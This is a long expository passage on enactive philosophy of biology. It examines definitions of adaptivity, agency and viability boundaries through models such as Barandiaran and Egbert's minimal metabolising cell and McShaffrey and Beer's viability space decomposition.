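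Bich and colleagues set five requirements for regulation:

1. The system must produce the regulatory subsystem itself, as *E. coli* does with these genes and proteins.
2. The subsystem must be dynamically decoupled from the network it regulates. It works at its own pace, and its activity does not depend on how fast the cell is producing it. A cell has only about four copies of the lac repressor, and what counts is whether they are attached to the DNA.
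3. A specific change inside or outside the system must set the subsystem off, such as the arrival of lactose.
4. The subsystem must switch the network from one way of working to another, here from living on glucose to living on lactose.
5. The new way of working must cope with the change that triggered it.

The basic Chemoton fails this test. Its three cycles are coupled because each uses what the others make in fixed proportions. Bich and colleagues argue that the template's copying threshold can only delay one cycle relative to the others, and that any response still comes from all three together. They therefore reject the suggestion, which they find in both Gánti and Di Paolo, that the threshold makes the template a rudimentary regulator. They allow for more elaborate Chemotons. If a template contained several kinds of building block, their order would not follow from the amounts the metabolism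 produced, so a mechanism that depended on the order could work independently of those amounts.

One practical argument they give for dedicated subsystems is that a network that responds through many local adjustments becomes slower and less reliable as it grows, while a specialised part can switch the whole system quickly. This is a good reason to expect regulatory subsystems in complex organisms. But it doesn't show that a small network needs one to respond differently to approaching and receding danger, which is all that Di Paolo's definition requires.

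But without some further condition on how a response comes about, Di Paolo's more permissive view makes it hard to say where simple chemical compensation ends and adaptivity begins. By Le Chatelier's principle, a chemical mixture at equilibrium shifts so as to oppose a change imposed on it. Di Paolo can say that a mixture in a test tube is not adaptive because it does not produce itself and has no viability boundary of its own. That doesn't help with a similar reaction inside a cell, where the shift may happen to keep the cell alive. The Chemoton is a borderline case, so it is weak evidence for either side.

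Barandiaran and colleagues have the opposite worry about dedicated parts. They argue in a note that regulation must emerge from the whole system and cannot come from a central controller. If a part followed a fixed norm regardless of the agent's current state, it would act on the agent like an outside constraint, and the norm would not be the agent's own.

Barandiaran co-wrote both this note and the earlier paper with Moreno, and the two can be reconciled up to a point. A partly decoupled subsystem need not be a central controller, and Barandiaran and Moreno, like Bich and colleagues, insist that it must contribute to maintaining the whole. But the accounts conflict over bacterial swimming. In the classical model, the receptors and signalling proteins that steer a bacterium work independently of its metabolism. Bich and colleagues see this independence as part of what makes the mechanism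 regulatory. By the note's reasoning, however, a steering mechanism that operated regardless of the cell's condition would not be following the cell's own norms.

### From adaptivity to agency

An adaptive system may regulate only its internal processes. The lac operon changes which enzymes a bacterium makes, and Barandiaran and Moreno call it adaptive but deny that it amounts to agency. The same applies to the Chemoton, if it is adaptive. It makes more membrane when its pressure rises, but it does not seek out food or move away from conditions that raise the pressure.

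For Di Paolo, behaviour is the regulation of structural coupling. A bacterium that drifts with a current is coupled to the water, since the two affect each other. When it swims towards sugar because its situation is getting worse, it also changes how they affect each other. Martínez Quintero and De Jaegher (2020) make a similar distinction in *Pregnant Agencies*. An adaptive organism adjusts its internal constraints to changes around it, while an agent also acts on external constraints.

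Barandiaran and Moreno explain why internal adjustment is often not enough. They use the term "essential variable" for a quantity, such as body temperature, that must stay within limits for the system to survive. In a system that depends on a constant flow of matter and energy, at least one essential variable is always drifting towards its limit, and the system cannot control all of them directly from within. For example, a bacterium cannot put more sugar in the water around it by rearranging its own chemistry, so to get more it has to change its relation to its surroundings.

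Barandiaran and colleagues turned these ideas into a general definition of agency. They were dissatisfied with definitions that rely on notions like perceiving and acting, which need explaining as much as agency does. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's artificial intelligence textbook, for example, defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving through sensors and acting through effectors. Barandiaran and colleagues proposed three conditions for agency, each necessary and together sufficient.

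An agent must have individuality, which means that it distinguishes itself from its environment. An observer can group a desk, a lamp and a computer together as a "workplace", but nothing about these objects makes them one thing. If an agent's identity always depended on an observer, the observer's identity would depend on another observer, without end. Some systems must therefore distinguish themselves, as a cell does by producing itself.

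**Interactional asymmetry** requires an agent to be an active source of its interaction with the environment. Barandiaran and colleagues consider defining this by which side supplies the energy, but a gliding bird gets most of its energy from the wind and is still acting. They also consider statistical measures of which side influences the other, but someone who dives off a cliff moves through the air much like someone who has fallen, so these measures would differ little for most of the descent.

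Their own proposal is that an agent modulates its coupling. They write the coupling as two equations and the modulation as a third:

d*S*/d*t* = *F*<sub>*Q*</sub>(*S*, *E*)

d*E*/d*t* = *G*<sub>*Q*</sub>(*S*, *E*)

Δ*p* = *H*<sub>*T*</sub>(*S*), with *p* ∈ *Q*

*S* is the state of the agent and *E* the state of the environment. The first two equations are symmetrical because agent and environment each change in a way that depends on both. *Q* stands for all the conditions that shape the coupling, and *p* for those the agent can change. In the third equation, the agent's own state changes *p* during some interval *T*. The diver uses her leg muscles to go from standing on rock to falling freely, and gravity then governs her descent as it would anyone's. The person who slipped went through the same change in conditions, but did not produce it by modulating the coupling. An agent must be able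 to modulate its coupling systematically and repeatedly, though it does not have to do so all the time.

**Normativity** requires the agent to modulate its coupling according to a norm of its own. An agent can fail at what it is doing, whereas a planet cannot fail to obey the law of gravity. Barandiaran (2025) generalises this contrast in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*: in agents, actions replace events, norms replace laws and goals replace equilibria.

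Barandiaran and colleagues try out the conditions on five cases, and only the last one meets all three:

| Case | Individuality | Interactional asymmetry | Normativity | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| A cell undergoing passive osmosis that benefits it | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A person having a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A kitten being warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
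| A bacterium swimming in a way that depends on its metabolism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The kitten example fails because the mother provides the warmth that helps keep the kitten within its viable range of temperatures. The tremor example fails because, although the person with Parkinson's disease produces the movements, they are not subject to any norm that the person's body has generated.

Barandiaran and colleagues' full definition of agency starts from an autonomous system, a precarious network in which each process depends on at least one other and enables at least one other. Such a system is an agent if it adaptively modulates its coupling with the environment. The definition doesn't mention being alive, and Tomczyk makes the same point about the three conditions for agency in *I Act Therefore I Live?*. Barandiaran and colleagues also leave open whether norms could arise from something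 other than metabolism.

However, they use "adaptive" more loosely than Di Paolo did in 2005. A change in the coupling counts as adaptive if it helps maintain some of the system's processes, even if the system does not distinguish one tendency from another. Under this definition, the tremor in one of their own examples would be adaptive in a cold room if the heat it produces helped keep the patient's temperature up, as it might. Elsewhere in the paper they require an agent to compensate for deviations from a norm, which would exclude the tremor. Di Paolo's original wording excludes it too, because the tremor does not depend on whether the patient is getting colder, whereas shivering starts when the body is cooling and stops when it has warmed up.

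## How can a viability boundary be calculated?

To test whether a system turns back from its viability boundary, one first has to find the boundary. Most attempts start from the work of W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who helped to found cybernetics. In *Design for a Brain* (1952), he described an organism by the essential variables that it has to keep within limits. Di Paolo's (2006) lecture slides list body temperature, sugar level and oxygen intake as examples.

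If an organism has two essential variables, each of its states can be plotted as a point on a graph, and the variables' limits enclose the states in which it is alive. Ashby used this picture to connect survival with stability. In a passage quoted in the online post *Cf: Cybernetics*, he imagines a mouse skilled enough to survive a certain threat every time. The threat may change the mouse's state, but only to another living state, so the set of living states is stable even though no single state is.

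The limits alone don't determine whether an organism can survive, because it can be inside them and already doomed. Suppose a car is heading for a wall and its brakes can slow it by at most 5 metres per second every second. At 20 metres per second, it needs 40 metres to stop. If the wall is 30 metres away, the car is still undamaged, but braking can't prevent a crash.

From the 1970s the French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin developed a theory of such cases. His central concept is the viability kernel, the set of states from which at least one course of action keeps the system within its limits indefinitely. For the car, the distance *d* to the wall must not fall below zero. The kernel contains only the states in which *d* is at least *v*²/10, where *v* is the car's speed. Aubin also defined a smaller set, the states from which every possible course stays within the limits. Regulation matters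 in the states that belong to the kernel but not to this smaller set, because there the system's survival depends on how it acts.

### Two problems with the older models

To calculate a kernel, a modeller needs to know the limits and how the system changes. In *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran and Egbert (2013) thought that modellers of living systems had made two mistakes about these limits.

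Barandiaran and Egbert find the viability limits too rigid. If crossing the boundary means death, the only norm is "do not cross", and an organism can never fail and then recover. Yet organisms often do. A starving animal, for example, may reach a state in which it will die unless something changes, and then find food. Di Paolo's definition of adaptivity improves on this by including tendencies and velocities, but Barandiaran and Egbert object that it gives no way to measure these or to tell how close to the boundary is "sufficiently close".

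Barandiaran and Egbert also complain that the boundary usually came from the modeller. In one group of models, the modeller set limits for food and water and then studied how a simulated animal stayed within them. In another group, the limits came out of a simulated metabolism, but the models included no behaviour relevant to them. Beer had admitted in 1997 that separating an animal's behaviour from its limits was somewhat artificial, though he thought it reasonable for studying behaviour. Barandiaran and Egbert's own earlier models had linked the two, but with rather crude limits. A simulated cell died when it ran out of catalyst or its membrane burst.

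The aim was to calculate a viability boundary that depended on how the cell's chemistry worked. For example, if above 57 °C a cell's reactions make waste faster than the cell can remove it, then 57 °C is a limit for that cell. A cell with different reaction rates would have a different limit.

### A chemistry with a threshold

Barandiaran and Egbert reduced metabolism to two quantities. *A* is the concentration of all the chemicals that make up the self-producing network, treated as if they were one substance, and *F* is the concentration of food. Two units of *A* can combine with one unit of *F* to make three units of *A*, and this reaction can also run backwards. Meanwhile *A* decays into waste that has no further effect. The concentration of *A* therefore changes as follows:

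d*A*/d*t* = −*k*<sub>b</sub>*A*³/6 + *k*<sub>f</sub>*FA*²/2 − *k*<sub>d</sub>*A*

The first term is the backward reaction, the second is production and the third is decay. Barandiaran and Egbert set *k*<sub>b</sub> to 0.45 and both *k*<sub>f</sub> and *k*<sub>d</sub> to 1, which gives

d*A*/d*t* = −0.075*A*³ + 0.5*FA*² − *A*

Production depends on the square of *A* because two units of *A* have to meet, which seldom happens when *A* is scarce. Decay is then faster than production. Production becomes faster than decay when *A* is plentiful, but at very high concentrations the backward reaction, which depends on the cube of *A*, is faster than both.

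Suppose *F* stays at 1.4. At *A* = 1, production adds 0.7 per unit of time and the losses come to 1.075, so the network shrinks. At *A* = 3, production adds 6.3 and the losses come to about 5, so it grows. At *A* = 9 it shrinks again. There are three equilibria, concentrations at which gains and losses balance: 0, about 1.76 and about 7.57. The equilibria at 0 and 7.57 are stable, since a network that starts near either one moves towards it. The one at 1.76 is unstable, since a network slightly above it grows to 7.57 and one slightly below it shrinks to 0.

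With less food, the unstable equilibrium and the upper stable one move closer together, until they meet and disappear. To find where this happens, divide the right-hand side of the equation by *A*. This leaves a quadratic, which has two solutions when *F* is high, one at the critical value and none below it. The critical value is

*F* = (2/*k*<sub>f</sub>)√(2*k*<sub>b</sub>*k*<sub>d</sub>/3)

or about 1.09 with these constants. If *F* stays below that, every network dies, however much *A* it starts with.

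The limits of 1.76 and 1.09 follow from the reaction rates, as Barandiaran and Egbert intended, and were not set by hand. The model shows how a boundary can arise from the same processes that keep a system going. It cannot show that real metabolisms have a threshold, because Barandiaran and Egbert chose a reaction that they knew would have one.

### Viable, precarious and terminal states

On a chart with *F* along the bottom and *A* up the side, each point is a state of the cell and its food supply. Barandiaran and Egbert call every point with some *A* left "living", which corresponds to the usual viability set. They then divide this living region according to what will happen next.

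In the viable region, the cell will survive if its food supply stays as it is. At *F* = 1.4, this region includes every state with *A* above 1.76. In the precarious region, the cell is alive but will die unless the food supply improves. All states with *F* below 1.09 are outside the viable region, as are states with more food but with *A* below the unstable equilibrium. Barandiaran and Egbert treat the edge of the viable region as the most important boundary, and a cell can cross it and come back. In their view, a natural system loses its viability when decay overwhelms its ability to sustain itself, which happens some time before it physically falls apart.

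The terminal region lies at the bottom of the chart. A cell there still has some *A*, but no change in its surroundings can save it, because something limits how quickly *F* can rise inside the cell, such as the rate at which food passes through the membrane. The equation doesn't include this limit. It implies that *A* grows whenever *F* is greater than 0.15*A* + 2/*A*, so even a cell with *A* = 0.1 would recover if *F* could jump at once to just over 20. One would have to add facts about the membrane to calculate where the terminal region begins.

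Some precarious states are more urgent than others, and Barandiaran and Egbert introduced the normative field to measure this urgency. For each precarious state, the field gives the smallest steady increase in *F* that would bring the cell back into the viable region in time. The increase is large where both *A* and *F* are low, because the cell is about to become terminal. It is small where the cell has a large stock of *A*, because there is more time to recover. At *F* = 1.0, for example, a cell takes about 3.2 units of time to fall from *A* = 10 to *A* = 3 (again by arithmetic from the equation).

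So the model ranks living states from better to worse, which the definition of autopoiesis does not do. Two cells can both be producing themselves and heading for death, while one needs a much bigger change than the other to survive.

### Three cells looking for food

So far the cell has been passive. Barandiaran and Egbert next put the same metabolism inside a body that can move around a flat surface, where food is most concentrated in the middle and thins out smoothly on all sides.

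The body moves roughly as *E. coli* does. It either runs in a straight line at constant speed or tumbles, turning to face a random direction. Every 0.01 time units, the simulation subtracts the previous food concentration from the present one and adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The cell tumbles if the result is negative and runs otherwise. After each tumble, it must run for 0.1 time units before it can tumble again. On a gradient with a peak of 2, the largest real change a cell could meet between two comparisons is about 0.017, so the result often has the wrong sign.

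Barandiaran and Egbert show typical runs by three cells that started at different distances from the food and moved for five units of time. The first cell drifted slightly the wrong way at first. By the time it was heading for the food, its *A* was down to about 2, and it entered the terminal region even though it kept going in the right direction. The second cell began in the precarious region, moved towards the food, turned away from it, and then entered the viable region. It left that region once more before returning for good. The third cell also ended in the viable region.

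Barandiaran and Egbert define a cell's movement as norm-following when its effect on the cell's food supply correlates positively with the normative field. When the correlation is negative, the movement goes against the norm. The cell that wandered could therefore make two mistakes and still survive, which the rigid picture did not allow. The cell that died followed the norm for the last part of its life, but too slowly to survive.

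Barandiaran and Egbert use three runs to illustrate how to judge a movement by its effect on the chances of survival. They do not use them to show how often this strategy works, and three runs would be too few for that.

### Adaptive and futile states

Random tumbling makes it hard to tell which starting points are safe, so Barandiaran and Egbert also studied a cell that always moves straight towards the food. If *x* is its distance from the peak, the food concentration is *F* = 2e<sup>−*x*²</sup>, and the cell moves at a speed of *k*<sub>m</sub>*x*, slowing down as it gets closer. The concentration around it then rises at a rate of 2*k*<sub>m</sub>*x*²*F*. Since *x*² equals ln(2/*F*), the distance drops out:

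d*F*/d*t* = 2*k*<sub>m</sub>*F* ln(2/*F*)

with *k*<sub>m</sub> = 0.1. This equation and the one for *A* together determine what happens to a cell from any starting point.

Every cell that lasts long enough ends up at the peak, so its survival depends on how much *A* it has left by then. The equations imply that a cell at *F* = 2 grows towards *A* ≈ 12.2 if it has more than about 1.09 and dies if it has less. Tracing backwards from this threshold gives a curve across the whole chart. Only cells that start above the curve reach the peak with enough *A* to recover.

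The curve divides the precarious region in two. Barandiaran and Egbert call the part above it the adaptive region, where the cell would die if it stayed where it is but survives by moving as it does. They call the part below it the futile region, where the cell dies even though it behaves correctly.

A futile state need not be terminal. A cell in a terminal state cannot survive because of its own chemistry and membrane, whereas a cell in a futile state may be unable to survive only because it is slow or the food is far away. The adaptive region therefore depends on both the cell and its surroundings. The same cell would have no adaptive region in a place with no food gradient.

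This closely connects the model to Aubin's kernel, which contains every state from which some available course of action would keep the system going. The simulation's adaptive region contains only the states from which the cell's actual behaviour would do so. A cell with a bad strategy could therefore be inside the kernel and still die.

### A worked example

Three cells start where *F* = 1.0, which is below the critical value. Two have *A* = 3, and one of these stays put while the other climbs towards the food. The third has *A* = 1.5 and also climbs. The figures below are calculated from Barandiaran and Egbert's equations.

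| Time | *F* for a climbing cell | *A*, from 3, staying put | *A*, from 3, climbing | *A*, from 1.5, climbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 1.13 | 2.47 | 2.74 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 1.26 | 1.89 | 2.99 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 1.37 | 1.27 | 4.37 | 0.23 |

All three cells lose *A* at first. A cell that starts with *A* = 3 initially makes 4.5 per unit of time and loses 5.025, a net loss of 0.525. The cell that stays put never makes up the difference.

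The cell that climbs from *A* = 3 keeps shrinking for about one unit of time, even though its surroundings are improving. It grows only when *F* exceeds 0.15*A* + 2/*A*, which is about 1.12 at the start and rises slightly as *A* falls. Its food supply reaches this threshold, by then about 1.14, when *A* has fallen to 2.74. The cell then grows and regains its original stock by *t* = 2.

The cell that starts with *A* = 1.5 needs *F* to be above 1.56 before it can grow. It climbs as fast as the other cell, but the food it needs increases faster than the food it reaches, because the less *A* it has, the more food it takes to sustain what is left. After about 0.7 units of time, the requirement passes 2, which is more than there is even at the peak, so climbing can no longer save the cell.

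At *F* = 1.0, the dividing line between adaptive and futile states lies between *A* = 2.4 and *A* = 2.5, but it would be different for a faster cell. The climbing cells in the table start about 0.83 from the peak and approach it at a speed of only 0.08, while the run-and-tumble cells travel at a speed of 1. If the cell with *A* = 1.5 ran straight to the peak at that speed, after half a unit of time it would have *A* ≈ 1.39 and *F* ≈ 1.79, which is enough food to grow, so it would live.

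### How close is close, and how fast is fast?

A model like this can quantify the vague parts of Di Paolo's definition. A cell is close enough to the boundary for its response to matter once it is in the precarious region. Whether it is precarious depends little on how much *A* it has. A cell with *A* = 10 at *F* = 1.0 is precarious, while one with *A* = 2 at *F* = 1.4 is viable. The normative field gives the required speed, which is how fast conditions must improve to bring the cell back.

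It is harder to say which line in the model is the viability boundary Di Paolo had in mind. He requires that an adaptive system not reach the boundary with an outward velocity. Suppose the boundary is at *A* = 0, where the cell has disintegrated. When *A* is very small, its rate of loss is almost exactly proportional to *A*, so *A* approaches zero without reaching it. No cell in the model reaches this boundary, so even the cells that Barandiaran and Egbert describe as dying would meet the requirement.

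The edge of the viable region does not fit the wording either. The wandering cell left that region and later recovered, and it would be odd to call the cell non-adaptive just because it left. The line between the adaptive and futile regions fits best, because a cell that crosses into the futile region cannot recover. But this line moves if the cell gets faster, so one can't fix the boundary first and then ask how well the cell avoids it.

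The model also has the weakness Barrett saw in enactive norms. The normative field is zero in the viable region, so a cell that keeps climbing there is not following any norm, even though it ends up with more *A*.

Barandiaran and Egbert describe norms as having a "virtual character" because the normative field compares what would happen to the cell under different conditions. They acknowledge that the field is not a mechanism and has no effect on the cell. Maturana and Varela would attribute the comparison to an observer, but the reaction rates determine the result. Given those rates, the threshold at *F* = 1.4 is 1.76 whether or not anyone calculates it. One could draw a similar chart for a candle flame, though, so the calculation does not settle whether staying inside the boundary is good *for* the cell.

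### What the model leaves out

Barandiaran and Egbert acknowledge that the cell in their model has only one internal quantity and one kind of food. A real organism has many of each, and it might have several separate viable regions with dangerous states between them. It could then be hard even to define the smallest change that leads to safety, because several equally good routes might lead to different regions.

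The model's chemistry is also fixed, with reaction rates that stay the same throughout. Animals' viability boundaries, by contrast, can move during their lives. Animals that meet a poison in gradually increasing doses can come to tolerate amounts that would once have killed them. Barandiaran and Egbert also mention a simulated cell, by Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo and Fabio Mavelli, that makes peptides which change how far its membrane can stretch.

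The model is also not an agent by the definition that Barandiaran had helped write. Barandiaran and Egbert concede that a single self-amplifying reaction is not enough to make a biological individual. The cell's movement also depends entirely on the food around it, so the cell does not modulate its relation to its surroundings in the required sense. It follows its norm without responding to its own *A*.

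In the simulation, the cell does itself no harm by heading for more food whatever state it is in, because more food is always better there. It can go wrong only by moving slowly or misjudging the direction. For most things that organisms need, more is not always better. Too much water, salt, heat or oxygen can kill, and too much of one nutrient may be useless without another.

### More than one way to die

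*Viability Space Decomposition* (McShaffrey and Beer, 2026) models a cell containing two kinds of molecule. Each is made from its own food and speeds up the production of the other. The cell starves if the concentration of either molecule falls below 0.1, and it bursts from an inflow of water if their combined concentration exceeds 20. On a chart with the concentration of one molecule along each axis, these limits enclose the living states in a triangle.

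With the food supplies that McShaffrey and Beer chose, a healthy cell settles at concentrations of about 13.8 for the first molecule and 4.7 for the second, a total of 18.5. A cell that starts with 10 of the first and 9.9 of the second has plenty of both, and it would settle in the healthy state if its membrane could stretch a little further. But the first molecule builds up faster than the second decays, so the total rises. A calculation from their equations shows that it passes 20 in less than half a unit of time, and the cell bursts before it can reach the healthy state.

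More food can be just as dangerous, and a cell that always headed for more would die. If the first food rises by a quarter, from 28 to 35, the chemistry tends towards a state with a total of about 22 (again by arithmetic). This is outside the triangle, so a previously healthy cell will grow until it bursts.

To find which states are safe, McShaffrey and Beer look along the edge of the triangle. At some points on the bursting line, the cell's state is moving outwards and the cell dies. At others, the state is moving back inside. Between them is a point, at about (14.8, 5.2), where the state moves exactly along the line. Running the equations backwards from this point gives the path of a cell that just touches the line and survives. This path separates the cells that burst from those that do not.

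McShaffrey and Beer call such a path a mortality manifold. In Barandiaran and Egbert's model, the curve leading to the threshold at the food's peak was enough to separate the living from the dying. A hard upper limit blocks some routes that would have led to safety, so more curves are needed to separate the two. McShaffrey and Beer also treat death as an event at a definite time, when the state reaches the boundary with an outward velocity, which is close to Di Paolo's wording. Their minimum of 0.1 prevents a cell from dwindling forever without dying.

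Most researchers look for safe states by running simulations from a huge number of starting points. McShaffrey and Beer did this to check their method. They used a million starting points for the cell just described. For a second cell, which can move between two foods at opposite ends of a line, they used a million for each of nine positions. This cell heads for whichever food makes the molecule it has less of. Its calculated boundaries revealed two thin regions of fatal states that were hard to detect in the simulations.

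In another of McShaffrey and Beer's models, two cells affect each other. One of them always starves or bursts if it is alone, whatever state it starts in. Next to the other cell it can settle into a stable state, so whether its present condition is safe depends on whether its neighbour lives. Barandiaran and Egbert's chart cannot represent this dependence, because it treats the surroundings only as a supply of food. McShaffrey and Beer warn that none of their models represents an actual biological system.

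### Boundaries that nobody drew

To gain this precision, McShaffrey and Beer went back to setting the limits by hand. They chose the values 0.1 and 20, which do not follow from the equations for the two molecules. Barandiaran and Egbert had objected to choosing limits this way.

*Matters of Life and Death in Computational Cell Biology* (McShaffrey, Agmon and Beer, 2025) calls limits of this kind extrinsic, whereas intrinsic limits arise from the breakdown of the processes that regenerate the cell. Extrinsic limits are the norm in cell biology. Some models of cell death follow the build-up of enzymes that take a cell apart but never specify the amount at which the cell counts as dead. Others remove a cell when its energy supply or the surrounding oxygen falls below a threshold.

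Experiments don't settle where the thresholds should be. McShaffrey and colleagues report research which found that a cell can recover after the outer membranes of its mitochondria, which supply most of its energy, begin to leak, if enough mitochondria survive to repopulate it. Biologists previously thought that this leakage committed the cell to dying. Some dormant cells have almost no metabolic activity and can still revive. Researchers who wait until a cell has disappeared altogether can be sure that it is dead, but they may date its death much too late.

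Barandiaran and Egbert's model falls between the two kinds. The reactions determine its threshold, but the modellers chose in advance to represent the whole self-producing network by one number, *A*, and to count the network as dead when *A* is zero. A fully intrinsic calculation would have to start with the parts and work out which arrangements of them keep the system in existence.

In 2024, Beer, McShaffrey and Thomas Gaul calculated the viability boundary of the glider, a pattern in the Game of Life. They used the rules of the grid to work out the network of processes that re-forms the glider at each step. They could then sort every combination of a glider and its immediate surroundings by whether the next step preserves or destroys the glider. The combinations that destroy it make up its viability boundary, so researchers don't have to choose where the boundary lies. According to McShaffrey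 and colleagues, this kind of calculation is currently possible only for grids of this general kind, with a simulated chemical cell well out of reach and a real cell much further away.

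## Must an organism monitor its own condition, or will an outside sign do?

The cell in Barandiaran and Egbert's simulation moves towards food without sensing how much of its own network is left. If one cell has a stock of *A* = 10 and another has *A* = 1.5, both will respond to the same rise in food by moving in the same way, although the first could survive a while away from food and the second is close to death. Barandiaran and Egbert say that such a cell follows its norm "blindly". Its chemistry determines what is good for it but does not influence how it moves.

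Di Paolo's definition of adaptivity does not specify whether a system must monitor its own condition to tell dangerous tendencies from safe ones. The system might instead respond to a proxy, a signal that usually goes with a change in viability but is not itself that change. Food concentration is a good proxy in the simulation because more food is always better there.

### Why a blind cell goes the right way

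If the cell's condition does not steer it, something else must explain why it heads for food. In the simulation, the modellers designed the cell to do so. For real bacteria, Barandiaran and Egbert note the usual assumption that natural selection tuned the receptors, signalling proteins and flagella until swimming tended to be useful.

This explanation is awkward for enactive theory because it relies on the main rival account of biological norms. The philosopher Ruth Millikan holds that a trait works properly when it does what evolution selected it to do. A heart that no longer pumps is defective because earlier hearts helped their owners leave descendants by pumping. On this view, the norm comes from a population's history.

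Barandiaran and Egbert think a trait has its function before selection favours it. The function is what the trait does for a living system, and selection favours the trait because it does this. They can therefore work out what is good for a cell, its norm, from its present chemistry alone, because the norm comes from the cell's metabolism. But if the cell follows the norm blindly, without monitoring its own condition, its present chemistry does not explain why its movements match the norm. The cell inherited that match from its ancestors.

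To close this gap, Barandiaran and Egbert propose making the cell's movement depend on *A*, or on a combination of *A* and *F*.

### Letting metabolism steer

Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo had already published a minimal model of this idea in 2010, which they called metabolism-based chemotaxis. Chemotaxis is movement guided by chemicals. In the metabolism-based kind, a chemical changes how the cell moves by changing how well its metabolism is running, whereas in the classical picture receptors steer the cell independently of its metabolism.

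Suppose cells tumble more often when their metabolism slows down. They need no receptor to avoid a poison that slows their reactions, because it will make them tumble more and so tend to leave. If they need two foods together, they will gather only where they can get both, without a separate mechanism for comparing them. They will also ignore a chemical that resembles food but doesn't support their metabolism. Cells with one receptor for each food would need further machinery to do any of this.

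Barandiaran and Egbert mention later work on what this link could mean for evolution. One advantage is that if a mutation lets cells steered by their metabolism digest a new food, they can start gathering around it at once, whereas cells that depend on receptors might need a second mutation to find it.

Monitoring its own state can also mislead an organism. Suppose the simulated cell tumbled whenever its *A* was falling and ran whenever it was rising. The climbing cell that started with *A* = 3 lost stock at first while heading straight for the food, so under this rule it would have kept turning off the course that saved it. A cell with *A* = 9 where *F* = 1.4 would also tumble, though it is in no danger and is only settling to its stable level of 7.57.

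The rule can also trigger a response too late. If a cell with *A* = 3 drifted from *F* = 1.4 to *F* = 1.2, its stock would still be growing, so the cell would not react. Its stock would start to fall only when *F* dropped below about 1.12, barely above the level at which every network dies.

A cell's reserves lag behind changes in its surroundings, so a food sensor gives an earlier warning. But the sensor alone cannot show how urgent the danger is, because the same shortage threatens a depleted cell sooner than a well-stocked one. This is a good reason to monitor both food and reserves.

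Barandiaran and Egbert add that a cell can be sensitive to its own norms only if its viability boundary arises from its own processes. In their model, the network grows on one side of the boundary and shrinks on the other, so the cell could register the crossing. In McShaffrey and Beer's model, by contrast, nothing in the reactions changes as the total concentration nears the bursting limit of 20. The argument seems partly right, but a cell whose limit was set by the modeller could still contain a pressure sensor that made it eat less as it swelled. That cell would be monitoring its own condition, and only the match between the sensor's setting and the limit would need an outside explanation.

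### Bacteria that approach chemicals they cannot use

In the 1960s the biochemist Julius Adler tested which chemicals attract *E. coli*. He found that mutants unable to break down the sugar galactose still swam towards it. Ordinary cells also gathered around chemicals that closely resembled sugars and amino acids but gave them little or no nourishment, while some substances that they used readily did not attract them. Adler concluded that the bacteria detect attractants directly, without needing to metabolise them first.

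At least some of the signals that steer *E. coli* are therefore proxies for food. A receptor responds to a molecule's shape, and molecules of that shape are usually food where these bacteria normally live. In the experiments, the bacteria moved toward molecules with the right shape even when those molecules provided no nourishment.

In Barandiaran and Egbert's terms, a starving cell that moves towards a useless chemical neither follows nor violates its norm, because the movement does not change its food supply. They call such behaviour neutral, but point out that it is deadly for a cell in the precarious region.

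*E. coli* could still count as adaptive, because the definition requires only that a system turn back from danger "in some circumstances", and a bacterium in its usual surroundings often does. But the experiments show that behaviour in those surroundings is poor evidence of what a cell is monitoring. A cell that follows food and a cell that follows its own metabolism will both end up near food, and an experimenter can tell them apart only by changing either the food or the metabolism while holding the other constant.

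Some bacteria steer differently from Adler's. Barandiaran and Egbert cite experiments that confirmed metabolism-dependent chemotaxis in many species. One of the studies concerns *Campylobacter jejuni*, a common cause of food poisoning. It moves by energy taxis, meaning that changes in its own energy production guide it to the conditions in which it grows best.

### Inner signs can mislead too

Energy production is a proxy for viability, so a bacterium guided by energy taxis detects its viability indirectly, as *E. coli* does. A cell may be producing plenty of energy while its membrane is failing or its DNA is accumulating damage.

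The human urge to breathe depends mainly on the level of carbon dioxide in the blood, although the danger to the brain is a lack of oxygen. Carbon dioxide usually rises as oxygen falls. But swimmers who breathe hard before a dive get rid of carbon dioxide without storing much extra oxygen, and some of them faint under water before they feel a strong urge to come up. Their bodies are monitoring their own condition, but through a carbon dioxide level that no longer reliably indicates when oxygen is dangerously low.

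Perhaps every organism has to work this way. Viability depends on what will happen to a cell, and no present quantity inside or outside the cell measures that directly. Even *A* in the simulation is not enough to determine whether a cell is safe, because safety also depends on the food supply.

If so, the location of a sign matters less than whether the organism's condition affects its response. A hungry mouse and a full one usually respond differently to the same food. Barandiaran and Egbert's simulated cell would respond the same way in both conditions. A mouse that relied entirely on smell to find food could therefore be less blind than a cell that monitored one internal chemical and always reacted to it the same way.

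### Borrowing a gradient

*The Challenge of Normativity* (2025), which Barrett co-wrote, treats proxies as part of the solution. The paper sets a high standard for following a norm, requiring the organism to respond in the moment to a difference between better and worse. Behaviour that is beneficial by luck, or only because of past selection, does not count. People respond in roughly this way when a vague discomfort makes them shift about before they know what is wrong.

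No organism could respond to its entire normative field, which depends on every condition that affects its survival. Humans, for example, cannot sense deadly levels of radiation. Barrett and colleagues therefore suggest that early life made use of gradients that simple systems already followed for physical reasons. If following such a gradient usually improved an organism's chances of survival, the gradient could stand in for the normative field. They look for the ingredients this would require in three models.

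The first, Barandiaran and Egbert's cell, has a norm that comes from its own chemistry, but the modellers added its attraction to food separately.

The second comes from experiments with metal beads in a shallow dish of oil. In one set-up, the researchers applied 26,000 volts, and after about 40 seconds the beads joined into a branching, tree-like structure. Such trees look as if they were trying to preserve themselves, because they repair themselves after damage, move towards sources of charge and change shape to get round obstacles.

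A simpler description uses the system's rate of entropy production, which is roughly how fast it dissipates electrical energy. This rate rises sharply when a tree forms. According to a proposed principle of maximum entropy production, systems that an energy supply keeps away from equilibrium tend towards states that dissipate the energy faster. A tree that moves towards such states also happens to last longer, so the rate of entropy production serves as a proxy for its survival.

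The beads respond to their surroundings in more varied ways than the simulated cell does, but it is doubtful that the tree they form is an individual with norms of its own. The tree and the charges on the oil affect each other, but the voltage and the size of the dish affect the tree without being affected by it. If dissipation coincides with survival because of these outside conditions, then the experimenters arranged the match, much as the modellers did for the cell.

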